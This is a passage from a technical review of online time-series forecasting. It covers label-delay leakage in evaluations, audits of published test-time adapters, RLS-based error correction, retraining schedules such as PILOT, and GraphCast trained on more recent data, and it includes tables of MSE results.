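| ETTm1, DLinear | Group of RLS filters | 1.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| ETTm1, DLinear | Gradient steps, large | 1.53 | 0.25 | 2.13 |
| Weather, DLinear | RLS, memory of 100 examples | 1.41 | 0.79 | 12.51 |

In the second row, the error under honest timing is 110% higher than the leaky error. This is the largest gap that Fentazi and colleagues highlight, but their full results contain much larger ones, including those in the last two rows. On ETTm1 with DLinear, the large gradient steps gave the lowest leaky error of any method, yet under honest timing they made the forecast worse than it was with no correction. Correctors that react quickly gain the most from a leak because the outcomes they have just trained on are mostly the next ones they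 have to predict.

Fentazi and colleagues trace the leaky set-up to FSNet, an online forecasting method published in 2023. That same year, an appendix to the paper on OneNet, another online method, showed that methods' performance collapsed when feedback arrived late. The papers on Act-Now (2024) and DSOF (2025) then used tests without the leak, and a 2025 study of the method CEP found online methods doing worse than naive baselines.

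Liang and colleagues make the same criticism of newer adapters, which they say all rely on future outcomes to some degree. This seems too strong for three of the adapters they cite, TAFAS, PETSA and DynaTTA, because when Fentazi and colleagues set the delay to the shortest value that avoids using future outcomes, their patches did not change the released code's behaviour.

The delay also depends on how far ahead the model's training targets extend. A one-step model trained with teacher forcing can learn from each observation as soon as it arrives. A direct 24-step forecaster has to wait 24 steps for a complete target, and so does a recursive model trained on its own 24-step rollouts.

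### Four published adapters under honest timing

Fentazi and colleagues audited four gradient-based adapters. TAFAS places small modules before and after the frozen network. PETSA does the same with fewer parameters, COSA corrects only the output, and DynaTTA changes only the input, by an amount that depends on how far recent inputs have shifted. Fentazi and colleagues ran the released code for all four on PatchTST networks trained with its recipe, and enforced the label delay inside the update loops.

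Each network trained on the first 25% of a series, with another 5% for validation, and then forecast the remaining 70%. For each forecast, it took 96 values as input and predicted the next 24 all at once. The networks never used their own predictions as input, so the audit tests retraining as a remedy for drift during the test period, not for compounding error.

The table gives MSEs at a delay of 24 steps, the shortest that avoids using future values. Persistence repeats the last value, and the seasonal forecast repeats the last season. The RLS bank runs six filters with different forgetting factors and takes the median of their six outputs and the frozen forecast.

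| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.836 | 2.574 |
| Seasonal forecast | 0.963 | 1.484 | 1.768 | 6.456 | 0.783 |
| Frozen network | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
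| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | not run |
| RLS bank | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |
| ELF, re-implemented | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | not run | not run |

On ETTm1, all four adapters lowered the average error. DynaTTA cut it by 60%, and ELF cut it by more. On the other four datasets, the largest statistically significant gain by a published adapter was TAFAS's 0.5% on Traffic, but TAFAS increased the error there when the labels arrived later. On Electricity, all four adapters made the forecasts significantly worse, by 1% to 39%. PETSA was significantly worse than the frozen network on all four of these datasets.

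Longer delays did the most harm on ETTh2. With a delay of 96 hours, COSA's error rose to 2.13 and the RLS bank's to 1.75, against 1.37 for the frozen network. ELF's error was 1.33, because it shifts weight back to the frozen network when its linear model forecasts badly.

COSA's poor result on ETTh2 depends on its settings. With the settings from its released script instead of the repository's defaults, its error was about 1.24 at every delay, and Fentazi and colleagues found no real difference from the frozen network. On ETTm1, however, the script's settings gave a smaller gain than the defaults. A utility choosing settings before deployment would not know which would work better on its data.

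Label delay is also why the RLS bank takes a median. Using whichever filter has been most accurate so far gave an MSE of 10.52 on Weather with DLinear, compared with 0.80 for the median. Under that rule, a filter that starts to fail stays in use until the true values for its bad forecasts arrive, up to 24 steps later, and a few such episodes account for most of the average error. The median needs no feedback, but it doesn't help when most of the filters are wrong at the same time.

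The RLS bank was also much faster than the published adapters. On the transformer data, it took 0.056 milliseconds per step on one processor core, compared with 5 to 8 milliseconds per update for TAFAS and PETSA and about 150 for DynaTTA. ELF took about 7 milliseconds per step, so it did not share this speed advantage. In a separate comparison, simple gradient correctors diverged at between three and eleven of their twelve settings on every combination of dataset and forecaster.

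The training recipe mattered more than any adapter. PatchTST trained with Fentazi and colleagues' recipe had a frozen error of 6.80 on ETTh2 and 119.6 on Electricity, compared with 1.37 and 4.76 in the table. On ETTm1 their recipe did better, with an error of 1.14 against 1.52. The load of at least one of the 321 Electricity customers jumped to a new level just as the test period began, and a few such customers may account for most of the average error on that dataset.

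### Drift or a poor initial fit?

A gain from updating doesn't prove that the system changed, because the updated model was also trained on more data. The frozen networks in the audit were trained on only a quarter of each series.

The RLS filters on ETTm1 help separate these causes. The frozen DLinear model had an error of 1.534. A filter with $\lambda = 1$, which weights all past examples equally, reduced the error to 0.585, and the best forgetting factor reduced it to 0.559, so about 97% of the improvement did not require discounting older examples. If the right correction had kept changing, the filter with equal weights should have done worse than the best one by a larger margin.

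With PatchTST, letting the filter only rescale and shift the forecast barely helped, lowering the error from 1.138 to 1.127. Adding the latest observation and the value one season earlier lowered it to 0.651. Both values were already in the network's input, so the network was not using them well. The best result on ETTm1, 0.515, came from ELF's linear model alone, which does not use the network's forecast. The improvement seems to come more from correcting a poor fit than from tracking a changing system, although a single lasting change at the start of the test period would produce a similar pattern. Stopping the filter's updates after a few months would help test for continued drift, since the filter's error should then rise if the system keeps changing.

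Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back, Correct Forward*, also use only outcomes that have already arrived, and their results are more favourable. Their method relies on the overlap between forecasts. When the value for noon arrives, it reveals the error of the one-hour forecast issued at eleven, the two-hour forecast issued at ten, and so on, which gives one fresh error for every lead time. The method collects these errors in a vector $D$, learns by RLS how such vectors relate to the errors of the next full forecast, and adds the correction

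$$\alpha\, D\, W,$$

where $W$ is the learned matrix. The factor $\alpha$ is the best fraction $\delta^*$ from above, restricted to between 0 and 1 and estimated on recent forecasts that had no part in fitting the matrix. A small recurrent network then predicts some of the error that remains.

Yang and colleagues tested five forecasters on nine datasets, with horizons of 96 to 720 steps. Average MSE fell in 44 of the 45 combinations and stayed the same in the other, with a mean reduction of 4.16%. DLinear, the simplest forecaster, gained the most, at 8.37%. With five foundation models, the method improved results on 68 to 80 of 92 forecasting tasks, depending on the model.

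The method depended on learning the matrix. In a test on the Weather dataset, adding the latest errors to the next forecast unchanged raised the MSE by 63%, while the full method lowered it by 18%. Yang and colleagues also compared ways of estimating the matrix across three forecasters and four datasets.

| Estimator | Change in MSE | Share of cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | +26.4% | 0% |
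| RLS on a recent window | +7.1% | 46% |
| RLS with forgetting | −5.4% | 58% |
| RLS on all past errors | −9.7% | 81% |

Filters with long memories also did well on ETTm1, although the best one used some forgetting. In Yang and colleagues' tests too, much of the gain may come from weaknesses the frozen forecasters had from the start.

Their comparison with other adapters partly supports the audit. On the Electricity dataset, the frozen iTransformer, a Transformer model, had an error of 0.152 at a horizon of 96 hours. TAFAS raised it to 0.159 and PETSA to 0.160. At 720 hours, however, TAFAS lowered the error from 0.268 to 0.230. The audit tested only 24-step forecasts, so its conclusion may be too negative for much longer ones.

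Correcting errors in this way can lower average error without flattening the error curve. Yang and colleagues could predict part of DLinear's error on Electricity and Traffic at short and medium lead times. A correction that works best at those lead times reduces error less at long ones, so the remaining error grows by a larger factor as lead time increases.

### How often to retrain

The correctors above change after almost every observation. Retailers usually retrain whole models on a schedule, and Zanotti measured what they lose by retraining less often. He tested ten models, five of them neural networks, on two sales datasets. M5 contains daily sales of 28,298 product and store combinations at Walmart, and VN1 contains weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. The models forecast 28 days or 13 weeks ahead throughout a test year, under up to ten retraining schedules, from weekly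 to never.

| Retraining interval | Computing time | Point forecasts | Forecasts of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 100% | Baseline | Baseline |
| Two weeks | About 50% | Nearly unchanged | Nearly unchanged |
| About a month | Often 25% | Nearly unchanged | No significant loss on M5, best around here on VN1 |
| Never | About 10% | Error up by less than 5% | Error up by at most 5–6% |

The computing times are averages. On M5, the neural networks' savings in computing time levelled off at about 50%, while the other models' savings kept growing. Zanotti estimates that for a retailer the size of Walmart, going from weekly retraining to none would cut the annual cost of daily forecasts from about $750,000 to about $250,000.

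On VN1, less frequent retraining even improved the point forecasts significantly. The best retraining interval for an individual series, chosen in hindsight, was typically three to four weeks for point forecasts on M5 and eight to ten weeks on VN1. For uncertainty forecasts, it was about two weeks on M5 and four on VN1. Uncertainty forecasts may go out of date sooner because the spread of outcomes can change while the average stays the same.

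Zanotti attributes the small losses to stable demand in both collections, so the results are not evidence that rare retraining is safe when customers' behaviour changes. The test also lasted only a year, which is short given that in the growing heat network in Munich, the gain from refitting was about four times as large in the fourth year as in the first.

A fixed schedule may retrain in quiet periods and miss sudden changes. Kwak, Jung and Park (2027), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, therefore train a small network, called PILOT, to choose the moment. It reads summaries of recent forecast errors and predicts the quantity

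$$g_t = (\text{average MSE over the next 48 hours}) - (\text{average MSE over the last 48 hours}).$$

Kwak and colleagues use the term pseudo-label for $g_t$, the target for the network that decides when to retrain. They compute it from true outcomes in historical data. The forecaster never trains on its own predictions as targets. In use, PILOT triggers a retraining when its score rises more than one standard deviation above the running average, unless the last retraining was less than 100 hours ago. The forecaster then continues training on the latest 1,000 time steps.

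In tests on eight datasets, PILOT had the best average rank among seven policies with each of the three forecasters, though its margin over a fixed schedule was often small. The table gives MSEs at a horizon of 96 steps, with the average number of retrainings in brackets.

| Forecaster and data | No retraining | Fixed schedule | PILOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear, ETTh1 | 0.457 | 0.451 (16) | 0.450 (17) |
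| DLinear, Weather | 0.191 | 0.183 (18) | 0.182 (14) |
| iTransformer, ETTm1 | 0.485 | 0.401 (35) | 0.379 (17) |
| iTransformer, Exchange rates | 0.094 | 0.100 (7) | 0.113 (21) |
| TimesNet, ETTm1 | 0.538 | 0.398 (35) | 0.395 (20) |
| TimesNet, Traffic | 0.600 | 0.463 (17) | 0.471 (17) |

Whether a model was retrained usually mattered more than when. Retraining removed about a quarter of the error on ETTm1 and Traffic for TimesNet, a convolutional network that had high error without retraining. Across all eight datasets, PILOT was not significantly better than the fixed schedule when used with TimesNet. However, retraining made iTransformer's exchange-rate forecasts less accurate.

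Kwak and colleagues also tested timing by giving DLinear the same number of retrainings as PILOT but spacing them evenly. Even spacing was worse than no retraining on four of the eight datasets, with an error of 0.562 on ETTh1. This is hard to reconcile with their main results, in which a fixed schedule with 16 retrainings, one fewer than in this test, had an error of 0.451 on the same data. Something other than timing probably differed between the two experiments, so this test is weak evidence that timing matters.

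PILOT's training target, $g_t$, is also an imperfect guide to when retraining will help. Forecast error can rise because the model is out of date or because the coming days are harder to predict, and retraining helps only in the first case. Kwak and colleagues tried retraining whenever the true $g_t$ was high, which requires knowing the future. With TimesNet, this gave worse forecasts than PILOT on seven of the eight datasets. They also trained versions of PILOT on the measured benefit of retraining instead of $g_t$, and the average error changed by less than 2% for all three forecasters.

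### Training a weather model on more recent years

Few studies report how retraining affects a rollout. Lam and colleagues trained four versions of GraphCast on data from 1979 to the end of 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, then tested them all on 2021 and plotted their errors against lead time over ten days. Versions with more recent training data were generally more accurate, and they suggest that these versions pick up recent biases in the weather.

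Other tests of GraphCast gave similar results. In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), the version trained on data up to 2017 was a few percent less accurate by 2022 in forecasts one, three and five days ahead. This test-period drift in a recursive forecaster is small for a five-year gap. *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025) found no significant trend in the two-day error of one pressure variable between 1980 and 2023, but the model had trained on most of those years. Versions trained on data up to 2020 again did better in recent years than versions trained on data up to 2017.

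None of this shows that weather now evolves differently. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) notes that extending the training period also adds data, and that newer years come from better observations. Adding three years to 39 makes the training set about 8% larger. Better observations can also give forecasts more accurate starting points. However, GraphCast receives neither the year nor the composition of the atmosphere as input, so it can only learn about a warmer climate through its weights. Replacing the three oldest years with the three newest would control for the amount of data but not its quality.

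### The missing experiment

Few studies retrain a recursive forecaster during the test period and report its error at each lead time. Lam and colleagues come closest, but they trained each version offline and tested it on a single year. Research on adapters mostly uses forecasters that output the whole horizon at once, while research on self-fed training mostly keeps the weights frozen after deployment. It is therefore unclear whether combining retraining with self-fed training reduces error more than either does alone.

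A direct test would compare three networks of similar size on one long series: a one-step model trained with teacher forcing, the same model trained on its own rollouts, and a direct forecaster. Each would run once with frozen weights and once with monthly retraining on only the outcomes observed by then. All six versions would start a new forecast from the latest observations every hour. The experimenter would report the error separately for each combination of month and lead time.

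If retraining only counters test-period drift, the frozen and retrained versions of each network should start out equally accurate and differ more as the months pass. Any benefit of self-fed training should appear in the first month, mainly at long lead times. Drift could also reduce that benefit. A frozen model trained on its own rollouts has learned to handle the mistakes it made under the old conditions, but it may make different ones after the system changes. Its advantage over a teacher-forced one would then shrink with time, and retraining on new rollouts should restore it.

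A simulated series would make the result easier to interpret, because the experimenter could change the rule that generates it on a known date or leave the rule alone. The series with an unchanged rule is an important control, since any gain from retraining on it must come from having more data.
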